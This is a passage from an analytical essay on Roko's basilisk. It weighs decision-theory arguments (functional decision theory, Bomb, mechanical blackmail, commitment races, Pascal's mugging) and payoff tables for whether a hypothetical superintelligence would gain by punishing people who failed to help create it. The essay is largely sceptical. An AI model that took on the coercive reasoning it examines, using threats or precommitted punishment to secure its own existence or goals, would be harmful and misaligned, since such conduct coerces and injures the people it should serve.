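The threshold falls from about 0.5025 to about 0.5005. But if her guesses are no better than chance, the AI still loses, by 0.1 instead of 0.5. Rationing reduces the loss without making anyone better at predicting the policy. It may even make prediction harder, because she now has to distinguish an AI that punishes a fifth of refusals from one she could safely ignore because it punishes only a tenth.

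Yudkowsky wrote that there were further obstacles to the basilisk but withheld them in case somebody found a way around the ones already mentioned. The 2026 post questions whether these arguments are any good. Readers can't judge arguments they haven't seen, so these shouldn't reassure them much.

### Whether it is rational to follow such a policy

All this assumes that a rational agent could follow a policy that was against its interests after learning that the policy had failed. Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for doing so in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Causal and evidential theorists would both commit to taking one box if they knew beforehand that they would face the problem, and it seems odd to approve of the commitment but not of the act. An evidential theorist would also pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the box was full, although information shouldn't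 make a rational person worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the familiar argument that people who take one box end up richer.

MacAskill's main counterexample is called *Bomb*. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will certainly kill you. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she simulated you and predicted that you would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted that you would take the left-hand box, she would have put no bomb in it. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your example.

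A functional theorist takes the left-hand box because, if her procedure had that output, the simulation would have had it too, and there would almost certainly have been no bomb. MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong, because she can see the bomb. Her choice violates his principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which you should choose the option that brings you most when you know exactly what each will bring.

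*Bomb* is closer to the basilisk than the hitchhiker is. The hitchhiker pays for a ride she received, but the AI would take a loss by punishing when it never got any help. The original didn't help because she wrongly predicted that the AI would spare her. The AI knows that punishing will bring −1 and sparing will bring 0. Anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs should therefore accept Reply B, as long as the AI has nothing else to gain from punishing.

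Defenders of functional decision theory answer that we should judge the policy by its results across all cases, including those where the predictor was right. Even someone who valued her life at a trillion dollars would expect to lose only a trillionth of a dollar by being disposed to take the left-hand box, and would almost certainly save $100. Heighn makes the same reply in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* about a blackmailer who almost never errs. The decision happens first in the predictor's brain, so an agent who asks what to decide is also asking what the predictor foresaw.

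That is a good reply to *Bomb*, but it depends on the predictor's tiny error rate, whereas the original may be wrong about the AI half the time. A person can therefore take the left-hand box in *Bomb* and still think the AI should spare the recreation.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, describes someone who can avoid ruin by making a single one-dollar payment to a blackmailer. Someone who follows functional decision theory would refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz objects that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The AI is in a similar position, since it can no longer affect whether people helped it.

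A LessWrong user called dxu replied that the person in the story might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, in which case refusing could still prevent the blackmail. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. dxu's reply has some force when the predictor runs a detailed simulation. It has much less for the basilisk, where the predictor is a person imagining the AI, and the AI would have to wonder whether it existed only in that person's imagination.

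Schwarz also questions whether functional theorists do better. In any given situation, a causal theorist does at least as well as a functional one. The functional theorist does better only if we also count the situations that her disposition helps her to avoid or reach. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should count these, but thinks the engineer could get many of the same benefits by giving a causal agent different desires. For example, few people would try to blackmail someone known to be vengeful. An AI given vengeful desires would punish because it wanted to, like Kavka's vengeful agent.

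In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, who he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under the theory he should have children, even though he already exists. An AI that punished people to make its own creation more likely would be doing much the same thing.

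A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the case is impossible, because the chain of ancestors can never get started if every generation reasons exactly like the last. Schwarz replied that the match between father and son only has to be likely, which makes the case possible. Schwarz sees no sense in which the functional theorist does better in that version.

The best policy also depends on what other people do when they foresee it. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz invents a demon who puts the million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would take *both* boxes in the ordinary problem. Everyone facing this demon takes both boxes, but those who would ordinarily take one get $1,000, while those who would ordinarily take both get $1,001,000. A commenter replied that real life often rewards people whom others can trust, while demons like this one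 are rare.

People who respond to the threat of punishment by opposing the AI may not be rare. Roko predicted that a certain kind of AI would punish people, and concluded that nobody should build it. Suppose everyone can predict the AI's policy perfectly. If it will spare everyone, nobody helps or opposes it. If it will punish, 10% of people help, another 10% set it back by just as much, and the rest do nothing. The help and the opposition cancel out, but the AI still has to punish the 90% who didn't help. If each punishment sets it back by one unit, it loses an average of 0.9 units per person, so the policy leaves it worse off than sparing everyone, even with perfect prediction.

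The last group of objections is about whether functional decision theory gives the AI any definite advice. The AI has to ask what the original would have guessed if its decision procedure had produced a different output. But a procedure is like a mathematical function, so this amounts to asking what else would be different if 6288 + 1048 had some other answer. Schwarz notes that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a false statement. Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical, since mathematicians can reason about claims that may turn out to be contradictory. But they admit that working out which things depend on a procedure is "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

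MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about whether two systems are running the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and the reverse. The two calculators are doing the same thing if the sign means the opposite there, but different things if it means what it does here. He also thinks the theory implies sudden jumps. If we gradually make a simple physical process more like a thinking predictor, some tiny change must make it rational to take one box. For the basilisk, a slightly more detailed daydream about the AI would at some point make the original someone it should punish rather than ignore.

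Another critic's blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, goes further and argues that the theory yields no answer unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. Nobody has run an exact simulation of a future superintelligence, so on this view the theory could not give the AI a reason to punish anyone. The post also considers an obvious repair, in which the agent asks what it would expect to find if it learned that its procedure had a certain output. This yields definite answers, but it makes every correlation count, including those that functional decision theory was meant to exclude. An AI that reasoned this way would have to estimate whether people's fears were correlated with AIs that punish or with AIs that don't.

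## Threats to people who would never have helped

According to the corollary to Reply B, threatening someone is pointless unless she is responsive, meaning she would help only if the punishment were real. This is true of each unresponsive person considered individually, but an AI might still threaten her under a rule that also covers responsive people.

### Four kinds of non-helper

Some people never hear of the AI. A farmer who died in 1700, for example, could not have changed her plans in response to a machine that nobody had yet imagined.

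Others hear of the threat but cannot help, because they have no money to give and no useful skills. This group is smaller than it looks, since an AI could adjust its demand to what each person has. In Roko's scenario, the AI demanded all of a donor's disposable income, so only someone with none would have been unable to comply.

Many people could help but don't believe in the punishment. They might change their minds if they saw it happen, but an AI that doesn't exist yet cannot show them anything. Others think the AI may well punish them, but they still refuse to help because they never give in to threats.

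The threat has no effect on any of these people, yet they are the ones the AI would have to punish to carry it out. People who respond to the threat help the AI, so it has no reason to punish them. Roko's AI would have spared anyone who had ignored the subject, which exempts the farmer but not the disbelievers or the people who refuse on principle.

### Ten people in a thousand

Suppose that 1,000 people know of the threat and that none of them would help without it. The AI gains 100 for each person the threat moves to help and loses 1 for each person it punishes. If r of them are responsive, then

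net gain = 100r − (1,000 − r) = 101r − 1,000

| Responsive people | Gain from their help | Loss from punishing the rest | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| 9 | 900 | 991 | −91 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 950 | 4,050 |

The threat is worthwhile as long as at least ten people are responsive. With exactly ten, the AI punishes 990 people it could never have influenced. So we can't conclude that a rational AI would make no threat just because almost nobody would respond.

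If a person's help is worth H to the AI and punishing someone is a loss of c, the threat is worth making only if the responsive share is more than c/(H + c). If H is a million times c, one responsive person in a million is enough. But a benevolent AI like Roko's would count the suffering of conscious recreations as part of c. If H were 100, each punishment used 1 unit of resources and the AI also counted the recreation's loss of 50, c would be 51, and about a third of the people would have to be responsive. These sums assume that responsive people can tell whether the AI would punish them, which is doubtful.

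The 2016 LessWrong survey gives a rough idea of how many people might respond to the threat. *Roko's basilisk* reports that 1,275 of the 1,606 respondents had never felt anxious about the idea. The AI would need 16 of them all to be responsive for a net gain. If the 142 who had felt anxious (not counting the 189 who worry about everything) were all responsive, the threat would gain the AI 12,736. If only 14 of them were, it would lose 192.

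Anxiety is a poor guide to whether someone would respond to a threat, and most of it was brief. Of the 804 survey respondents who said how long they had worried, 711 had never worried for more than an hour. When respondents were asked whether they were worrying at that moment, 29 said yes and another 60 said yes, but only because they worry about everything.

Seventy-five respondents, about 5% of those who answered the question, thought Roko's argument was correct, although eight of them also said they didn't know what it was. They were about twice as likely as others to have donated to Yudkowsky's institute, but their donations made up only about 5% of the total, in line with their share of respondents. The survey's organiser suspected that people who worry about the basilisk tend to worry about AI already, and that they donate for that reason. If so, many of them would have donated without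 the threat.

The respondents also chose to take part, and they came from a community where far more people know the argument than elsewhere. Some of the people most distressed by the argument may have avoided a survey with a whole section on it, while others may have been keener to answer. The survey therefore can't show whether the real share of responsive people is above or below 1%.

The figure of 100 for each person's help may be much too high. Charles Stross pointed out that people living now will have only a very indirect part in creating a superintelligence. He was discussing blame, but remoteness also reduces what an AI could gain from a threat. Suppose a person's help has only one chance in a hundred of still making a difference after decades of other people's decisions. The expected gain from getting her to help falls from 100 to 1, and the AI then needs more than 500 responsive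 people in every 1,000.

People remote from an AI's creation also have a hard time knowing what would count as help, since a donation meant to speed up one AI might speed up a rival. Both points are weaker for someone who writes software for advanced AI today, because her work may be only a step or two removed from that AI.

### Threatening only the people who would respond

An AI that could identify the ten responsive people in the example would do much better by threatening only them. It would gain 1,000 and never have to punish anyone. Even a crude test would help. If the AI picked out nine of the ten and wrongly included 50 of the other 990, it would gain 900 and lose 50.

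However, a rule that the AI will punish only responsive people who refuse to help defeats itself. Anyone who refuses when the punishment is real has shown that she isn't responsive, so the rule never applies to anybody. A person who understood this would know that she could safely refuse, and the threat would no longer influence her.

The AI would have to choose its targets by traits that refusing would not change, such as having read about the basilisk and having money to spare. It would have to be willing to punish everyone with those traits who refused, including people it had misjudged. It could be sure of having nobody to punish only if it never misjudged anyone.

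An AI that cannot tell who responds to threats might have a reason to punish even people it knows its threats could not have influenced. If a bus company waived the fine for every passenger who said she would never have bought a ticket, it would soon sell few tickets. Similarly, if the AI spared everyone who refused on principle, people who do respond to threats could escape punishment by adopting that principle.

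Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people are responsive, 300 refuse on principle, and 650 are unmoved for other reasons. Punishing everyone who doesn't help gives the AI a net gain of 4,050. Sparing the 300 would raise this to 4,350 if nobody changed their behaviour, but the gain would fall by 100 for each responsive person who adopted the principle. If four or more did so, the AI would have done better to punish all 300.

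This argument for a general rule works only where a responsive person could get into the exempt group:

| Group the AI might exempt | Could a responsive person join it to escape? |
|---|---|
| People who never heard of the AI | No, because she already knows |
| People who could not help | Sometimes, by hiding her money or giving it away |
| People who did not believe in the punishment | Not at will, though she could pretend |
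| People who refuse threats on principle | Yes |

Under a general rule of punishment, people who refuse on principle have the most to fear, followed by disbelievers whom the AI cannot tell from people pretending not to believe. The rule gives the AI no reason to punish someone who had never heard of it.

### A rule for everyone who has ever lived

In some retellings, the AI punishes everyone who failed to help, whether or not they knew about it. *Roko's basilisk* estimates that perhaps 100 billion people have lived since 50,000 BC. If the AI gains 100 for each person the threat persuades to help and loses 1 for each person it punishes, a rule covering all of them would break even only if the threat persuaded about 990 million people.

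Suppose that 10 million people have heard of the basilisk and that 1% of them are responsive. The AI gains 10 million units from those 100,000 people. If it punishes everybody else who has ever lived, it loses nearly 100 billion units. If it punishes only the people who knew and refused, it loses 9.9 million, for a net gain of 100,000.

The wider rule could have a net gain if each person's help were worth more than about a million times the resources used to punish one person. But the narrower rule would bring in the same help with far fewer resources, so the AI would have no reason to prefer the wider one. "Everyone who knew" is also hardly more complicated than "everyone", and no one alive today could be mistaken for a farmer who died in 1700. This weakens the argument a defender might make that a rule without exceptions is easier for people to predict. The AI would also have no records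 of most of these people, so it would mostly be inventing the people it punished.

So people need not worry that the AI will punish their grandparents who died before 2010, at least if it punishes people only to influence them.

### Refusal as a policy

These calculations assumed a fixed group of principled refusers, but people can decide to join them. *Roko's basilisk* argues that everyone should, because a threat is useless against a person who ignores it. Yudkowsky suggested the same when he deleted Roko's post. He wrote that there was "an obvious equilibrium" in which people accept every mutually beneficial acausal trade and ignore all acausal blackmail, but added that nobody had proved it formally.

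Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with a problem they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, it stops only if the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer predicts her victim perfectly and runs the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay.

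Suppose the victim now receives a letter telling her that the program is running. Causal and evidential theorists both pay, because $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she blackmails them. A functional theorist would refuse even after receiving the letter. She reasons that if her decision procedure leads her to refuse, the blackmailer will have predicted this and not started the program. She never receives the letter if the blackmailer is a perfect predictor.

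Yudkowsky and Soares expect some people to find this odd. The functional theorist does not always refuse. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing loses an average of $900, which is better than always paying $1,000. If the error rate is above 0.1%, she pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, apparently a misprint for 0.11%.) The larger the threatened damage compared with the demand, the more accurate the threatener has to be for refusal to be the better policy.

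In Soares and Fallenstein's retro-blackmail problem, a researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy AI. The researcher may release a virus that will cost the AI and the researcher $150 million each unless the AI pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows all this and, before the researcher decides but after the code has been taken, has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay.

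An AI that started out with causal decision theory turns down this chance to rewrite itself, because the researcher is studying its old code and nothing it does now can affect how that code behaves. If the researcher's analysis shows that the AI will pay, the researcher will release the virus either way, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An AI that was sure the virus was coming would even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. A policy-based AI reasons that the version of itself in the old code will face the same question and answer it the same way. So if it rewrites itself, the researcher will have foreseen this and will not release the virus.

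The original is better off than either of these victims in one respect, because she can refuse without knowing that the damage is already on its way. She has received no letter, and nobody has released a virus.

In another respect she is worse placed. Both blackmailers suffer heavily if their victim refuses, whereas the AI loses very little:

| Threat | Threatener's gain if the target gives in | Threatener's loss if she refuses | Chance of success needed to break even |
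|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| Retro-blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 60% |
| Punishing a recreation | 100 | 1 | 1% |

The mechanical blackmailer has to avoid threatening anyone who might refuse, but the AI could still gain overall by threatening people who were each 98% likely to refuse.

One person's refusal may also be too little to change a general rule. If 50 of the 1,000 people are responsive, 41 of them have to become refusers before the AI stops benefiting from the rule. Someone who refuses alone reduces that benefit slightly and is still punished. Her refusal is enough only if the AI decides about each person separately, or if exactly ten people, including her, were responsive before she refused.

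Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar problem about voting. Ten people can each spend $1,000 to vote, and each will receive $1,000,000 only if all ten do. Causal theorists who know that the others are causal theorists may all stay at home, since each expects the others to. Functional theorists all vote, because each sees that the others are reasoning as she is. Similarly, people who thought alike about threats could all refuse to give in without meeting. But most people who hear of the basilisk have never studied decision theory and reject it for other reasons, so their choices may have little connection with a functional theorist's.

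### If the AI commits first

An AI might commit itself to punishing refusers and leave them to adapt, even if they hope it will notice that they can't be moved and spare them. Daniel Kokotajlo described this difficulty in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) for agents who consider only the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how their options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and give in to any credible threat, unless their reputation matters enough to stop them.

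Each of these agents has a reason to commit itself before the other does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

An agent moves first if it commits itself before learning what the other will do, regardless of which of them lives earlier. The original lives long before the AI, but if she imagines an AI committed to punishing refusers and helps because of that, the AI has in effect moved first. If the AI discovers that people like her always refuse and gives up the idea of punishing them, she has moved first. An AI determined to win would therefore commit itself before considering whether anyone would refuse, and would then carry out its threat even if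 doing so was pointless.

The AI would be gambling by committing itself so early, because if all 1,000 people refused, it would lose 1,000 and gain nothing. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying severely, without first checking that they agree on what bullying is. Years later they meet, and their commitments force them into an all-out war. The original and Roko's AI might similarly disagree about its demand, which she would see as a threat and the AI might see as a fair contribution to saving lives.

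Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when someone else appears to be committed. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. Yudkowsky considers $5 each to be fair. If someone demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player can expect slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help, because his answer depends only on the size of the demand. The same method works for larger demands:

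| Amount demanded | Chance of acceptance, just below | Demander can expect, just below | Other player can expect, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

This is less harsh than rejecting every unfair proposal, because Yudkowsky still usually gets something when the other person honestly disagrees about what is fair.

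The basilisk leaves much less room for compromise than the ultimatum game, where both players gain from a deal. The original gains nothing from the AI's demand, so the fair amount for her to hand over is arguably zero. The AI gains on average from a threat that has more than a 1% chance of working, so she can remove its incentive only by helping less than 1% of the time, which is almost the same as always refusing.

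This removes the AI's incentive, but it doesn't protect her from an AI that has already committed itself. Such an AI need not be stupid, because it might have expected to meet mostly people who give in, and decided never to revise its plan in case that weakened its threats. Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem since 2009, told Yudkowsky that he didn't know how to turn the reasoning about one game into a general decision theory.

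The question is still open. The LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first argued that a superintelligence could resist this kind of pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and made the weaker claim that the proposal could stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

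### Refusing without a prior commitment

Functional decision theory doesn't require a person to commit in advance to refusing a threat, so she can still refuse one she has only just heard of, even if she feels it is too late. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a functional theorist always acts as she would have committed herself to act, so she can work out the best policy after the threat arrives and follow it. A predictor responds to what she will do, whether or not she committed to it earlier.

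She may also fear that her past has already determined how the AI will treat her, because she once took the argument seriously or nearly gave in. The causal AI had a similar reason for not rewriting itself, since the researcher already had its old code. But an accurate prediction from her old diaries would include that she later thought it over and refused. A less accurate AI might class her as responsive because of those diaries, but its records would also show that she never helped.

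A causal theorist who received the blackmailer's letter would pay, and would regret not having committed herself earlier to refusing. With the basilisk, helping is worthwhile for her in the two-move game only if the chance of punishment is above one in five. If she expects the AI to reason causally too, she will put that chance close to zero.

Schwarz suggests that an agent could ask how things would stand if she were the kind of person who chooses a certain act. This is an ordinary question about a person, and she could ask it without accepting any particular decision theory. She also wouldn't have to imagine that a mathematical function has a different output, which functional decision theory requires.

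*Roko's basilisk* adds that decision theories don't bind human beings. Someone who has convinced herself that decision theory requires her to give in can still refuse. But she also can't bind herself to keep refusing. Kokotajlo once resolved to follow the best policy whatever he later learned, and was then glad that he couldn't bind himself to it.

An AI might therefore reason that any human who refuses has some chance of eventually giving in, and that in the example a chance of just over 1% would make the threat worthwhile. That follows only if whether she gives in depends on whether the AI would really punish her. If she gave in because she was tired and frightened, the AI would have her help without needing to punish anyone.

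## Whether a small remaining chance justifies fear

Nobody can be certain that Reply A or Reply B is right, and some people find this more frightening than any particular argument for the basilisk. Horosphere's 2026 LessWrong post defending the basilisk relies on this uncertainty. Horosphere observes that LessWrong users agree that the threat fails but disagree about why, and that none of their objections is conclusive. The post argues that a bad enough punishment would be worth avoiding even if its probability were 0.1%, and concludes that someone who has already thought hard about the basilisk should help speed up AI.

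Suppose that helping costs a person k and that the punishment would be a loss of L. If the chance of punishment is q₀ when she refuses and q₁ when she helps, helping is worthwhile when

(q₀ − q₁) × L > k

If L is a million times k, helping has to lower the chance of punishment by only one in a million to be worthwhile. But the formula uses the difference between the two chances, so a high chance of punishment gives her no reason to help if helping would not reduce it.

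### Multiplying the conditions

*Roko's basilisk* replies that the threat depends on about a dozen assumptions all being true, which is much less likely than any one of them being true. The table illustrates the arithmetic with five conditions, and all its figures are guesses.

| Condition, if those above it hold | Anxious guess | Middling guess | Sceptical guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence exists and has resources to spare | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
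| It punishes people for not having helped | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Its rule covers her | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| It can rebuild her accurately enough | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The recreation would be her | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| **All five** | **1 in 89** | **1 in 500,000** | **1 in 400 billion** |

The anxious answer is more than four billion times the sceptical one, and the second row contributes more to the gap than any other. People's actual guesses vary almost as widely. In December 2010, Roko wrote of "1/500 type numbers". In a later LessWrong discussion, one person thought that responding to the basilisk could change the chance of something significant by more than one in a thousand, while another put it nearer one in ten billion.

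The conditions are also not independent. An AI that punished people would probably have tried to collect records of them, so the fourth figure should be higher if the second condition holds. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.8 makes the middling answer eight times as large.

Anyone can make a conclusion look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Twenty independent steps, each with a probability of one half, have a combined probability of about one in a million. *Roko's basilisk* lists whether the copy's pain would feel the same to you and whether the copy would count as you as separate steps, though they are nearly the same question. It also requires timeless decision theory to be so obviously true that any Friendly AI would adopt it at once, but the threat requires only one AI that happens to use something like it.

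The fear could also come true in other ways, and their probabilities add to the total. The table leaves out the chance that she is already a replay, for example. For someone still alive when the AI arrives, the last two conditions don't apply, and the middle estimate rises to 1 in 10,000.

*Roko's basilisk* also claims that the more convincing a story is, the less likely it is. This is partly right, since extra details make a story more vivid but give it more ways to be false, and people often mistake vividness for probability. But evidence also makes stories convincing. Because the probabilities of its steps multiply, a person can find every step of the basilisk argument fairly plausible and still be wrong to find the conclusion plausible.

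### Pascal's wager and the many gods

In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to live as a Christian even if you doubt that God exists. The burden of a Christian life is finite and the possible reward is infinite, so any chance of the reward justifies the burden. The usual reply is the many-gods objection. As Philosophy Now's *Pascals Artificial Intelligence Wager* explains, many gods are possible, some of them might punish belief in the wrong one, and the wager gives no way to choose among them.

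According to *Roko's basilisk*, Roko compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager in 2020 and accepted that the objection to the wager also defeats the basilisk. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* blames the comparison partly on a temptation to "round off weird ideas to the nearest religious trope". That complaint is fair when applied to accounts of what Roko meant in 2010, since the original post argued against building such an AI. *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, a paper in the study of religion, examines the thought experiment's debt to older religious arguments and finds it significant that a community so opposed to religion returned to them. Neither point affects the objection, because someone who wonders whether to help out of fear is making Pascal's kind of bet, wherever the idea came from.

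| Possible AI | If she helped out of fear | If she refused |
|---|---|---|
| The basilisk | Spares her | Punishes her |
| One that resents having been created | Punishes her | Spares her |
| One that rewards its helpers | Rewards her | Leaves her alone |
| One that wants to discourage giving in to threats | Punishes her | Leaves her alone |

The second row matches the plot of *Roko's Wager* (Roth, 2022), a short story in which the AI takes revenge on the people who brought it into a world of "boredom and pain". An AI might belong in the fourth row because people who give in to one threat encourage more threats, including those made on behalf of the AI's rivals.

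If the AIs that would punish her for helping are exactly as likely as the basilisk, and as harsh, then q₀ and q₁ are equal and helping gains her nothing. Suppose instead that the two risks are only roughly equal, with a 1 in 500,000 chance that the basilisk punishes her for refusing and a 1 in 600,000 chance that the others punish her for helping. Helping then lowers her risk by 1 in 3 million. With a large enough L, even that reduction would justify helping, so the objection succeeds only if nobody can tell which risk is larger.

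### Whether anyone can rank the possible AIs

Horosphere thinks we can tell which kind of AI is more likely. We have no particular reason to expect a god who punishes believers or one who punishes unbelievers, but many people expect a superintelligence, perhaps within decades and on this planet. Most AIs would have a reason to want to exist, because an AI that doesn't exist can't pursue its goals. An AI that encourages its own creation therefore seems more likely than one that discourages it. Far more people have heard of the familiar basilisk than of any rival, which also makes it a natural focal point, an option people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to think of it.

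A LessWrong exchange, *many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, supports part of this. One participant suggested that a future AI could be anything. Another replied that people will build AIs to do useful work, rather than pick them at random from all possible minds. Most possible minds couldn't do that work, they argued, so many-gods arguments "don't work automatically". They added that the remaining range of minds is still enormous, and that their conclusion might be right anyway.

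*Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* argues that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for ignoring all religions but one when they consider Pascal's wager. A Jewish Pascal, a Christian Pascal and a Muslim Pascal would then each bet on a different religion. Each may be blameless, but that cannot make all three religions probable. In the same way, a frightened reader may be blameless for thinking only of the basilisk she read about, but that doesn't make it more likely than the versions she hasn't read about.

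The focal-point argument has the same weakness. The basilisk's fame among people who read about decision theory could make it more likely only by changing what AI developers build, and that fame might lead developers to guard against it.

The argument that AIs want to exist is better, but she cannot use it to decide what to do. Making one AI more likely makes its rivals less likely, and each rival would have had the same reason to want to exist. If she gives money to one laboratory and another builds the superintelligence, she has helped a rival of the AI that was built. Horosphere suggests that the possible AIs might cooperate and treat help to any of them as help to all. They might, but they might equally agree to leave humans alone, and nobody has a method to work out which.

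Exact symmetry is hard to believe, but the claim that nobody has grounds for a ranking doesn't depend on it. A seat belt is worth wearing even though the chance of dying on a short drive is well below one in a million, because we have plenty of evidence that seat belts lower that chance. With the basilisk, revising one guess about AI rivalries can change the sign of q₀ − q₁, and a larger L only makes the resulting swing larger. A person's ordinary reasons for helping or not helping to build AI are a much better guide.

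### Whether rewards would work better than threats

Another LessWrong essay from 2026 accepts that AIs which encourage their own creation are especially likely to exist, but argues that the basilisk is a poor example of one. People who believe they are working towards something good can discuss it openly and recruit others. The basilisk makes some people ill, and most people who hear of it dismiss it. Longer punishments also take more computing, so an AI with a fixed amount of computing power could threaten fewer people with them. The essay concludes that the most successful AI of this kind would offer its helpers something worth having and not be very harsh to everyone else, and that the best course is still to build an AI that serves human values.

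The earlier example of 1,000 people supports this. In it, the AI gains 100 units for each person who helps and loses 1 for each person it punishes. If it instead promises each helper a reward that uses 1 unit, it still gains 100 from each helper but uses units only on helpers.

| People who respond | Net gain from a threat | Net gain from a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 990 |
| 100 | 9,100 | 9,900 |
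| 500 | 49,500 | 49,500 |
| 900 | 89,900 | 89,100 |

A threat uses resources on people who ignore it, while a reward uses them on people who respond. If both would draw the same number of responders, the reward uses fewer resources when less than half of the people respond, so an AI that expects most people to ignore it should prefer rewards.

A defender of the basilisk could reply that the numbers would differ, because people will do more to avoid terrible pain than to gain even a wonderful reward. Rewards also share a weakness with threats, since the AI would rather have people believe in a reward it never gives. So the comparison doesn't show that any AI will reward anyone, but it does undermine the claim that an AI wanting to exist would naturally choose threats over offering only rewards, which would give people no reason to be afraid.

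### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky introduced the name "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 for a problem like Pascal's wager but without infinite rewards. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a huge reward the next day. Pascal's utility function is unbounded, and he considers 2,000 happy days twice as good as 1,000. The mugger can therefore raise his offer until it outweighs Pascal's doubts. He finally promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. If Pascal gives this promise a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days to him, and he should hand over the wallet.

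*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a policy of ignoring blackmail works against muggers who make threats, but not against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward. Refusing threats is therefore not a general solution to the problem of tiny probabilities.

Horosphere denies that the basilisk is a case of Pascal's mugging, because a superintelligence is far more likely than a mugger with magic powers. That comparison is right, but a superintelligence that punishes people for not helping is much less likely than a superintelligence of any kind. The post's appeal to a bad enough punishment is also the same argument the mugger uses, since he answers every doubt by raising the stakes.

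Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, uses "fanaticism" for the view that, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. Most people find this hard to accept, but rejecting it creates other problems. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value risky prospects has at least one of three unattractive features.

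To see why, imagine that you are sure to live one more good year. Someone offers to multiply the number of years by 1,000 and your chance of getting them by 0.99. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 1,000 trades, your chance of getting any years at all is about 1 in 23,000. On a *reckless* theory, this final gamble is still better than the sure year. On a *timid* theory, you should stop at some point, which means refusing an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. On a *non-transitive* theory, each trade can improve your position without the final gamble being better than the sure year.

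In a *Summary* of the paper, Francis says it would be timid to go without toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark because tomorrow's lottery ticket might win.

One way to resist the mugger is to put a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. If nothing could be more than a million times as bad for the original as helping the AI, she could ignore any threat with a probability below one in a million. But once a harm was close to the limit, a thousand times as much suffering would count as hardly any worse, which is implausible.

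She could instead treat very small probabilities as zero. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, this protects people from Pascal's mugging. But it is hard to decide where to set the threshold and what to apply it to. If she ignores every chance below 1 in a million, she would ignore each of a thousand AIs that had a 1 in 2 million chance of punishing her, even though together they amount to a chance of about 1 in 2,000.

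A third proposal is to treat extraordinary claims as less likely the more is at stake. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a version of this for muggers who say they can affect vast numbers of people. He argued that very few people could ever be in a position to decide the fate of so many, so the claim becomes less likely as the number grows. Yudkowsky objected that we would then have to reject some scientific theories however strong the evidence for them. Hanson's version is also less useful against the basilisk, because it threatens one person at a time.

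Finally, she could accept fanaticism. But a consistent fanatic would have no special reason to worry about the basilisk, because she would also have to consider every other improbable disaster, including much larger ones. Helping could contribute to one of these, since speeding up AI before people know how to control it slightly raises the risk to everyone alive. Horosphere has written that the basilisk makes them unwilling to contribute to AI alignment, the effort to make AIs pursue the goals people intend. A fanatic who counts a tiny chance of one person's punishment must also count a tiny chance of harm to eight billion people, which makes the cost k much greater than a donation.

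### Living with the fear

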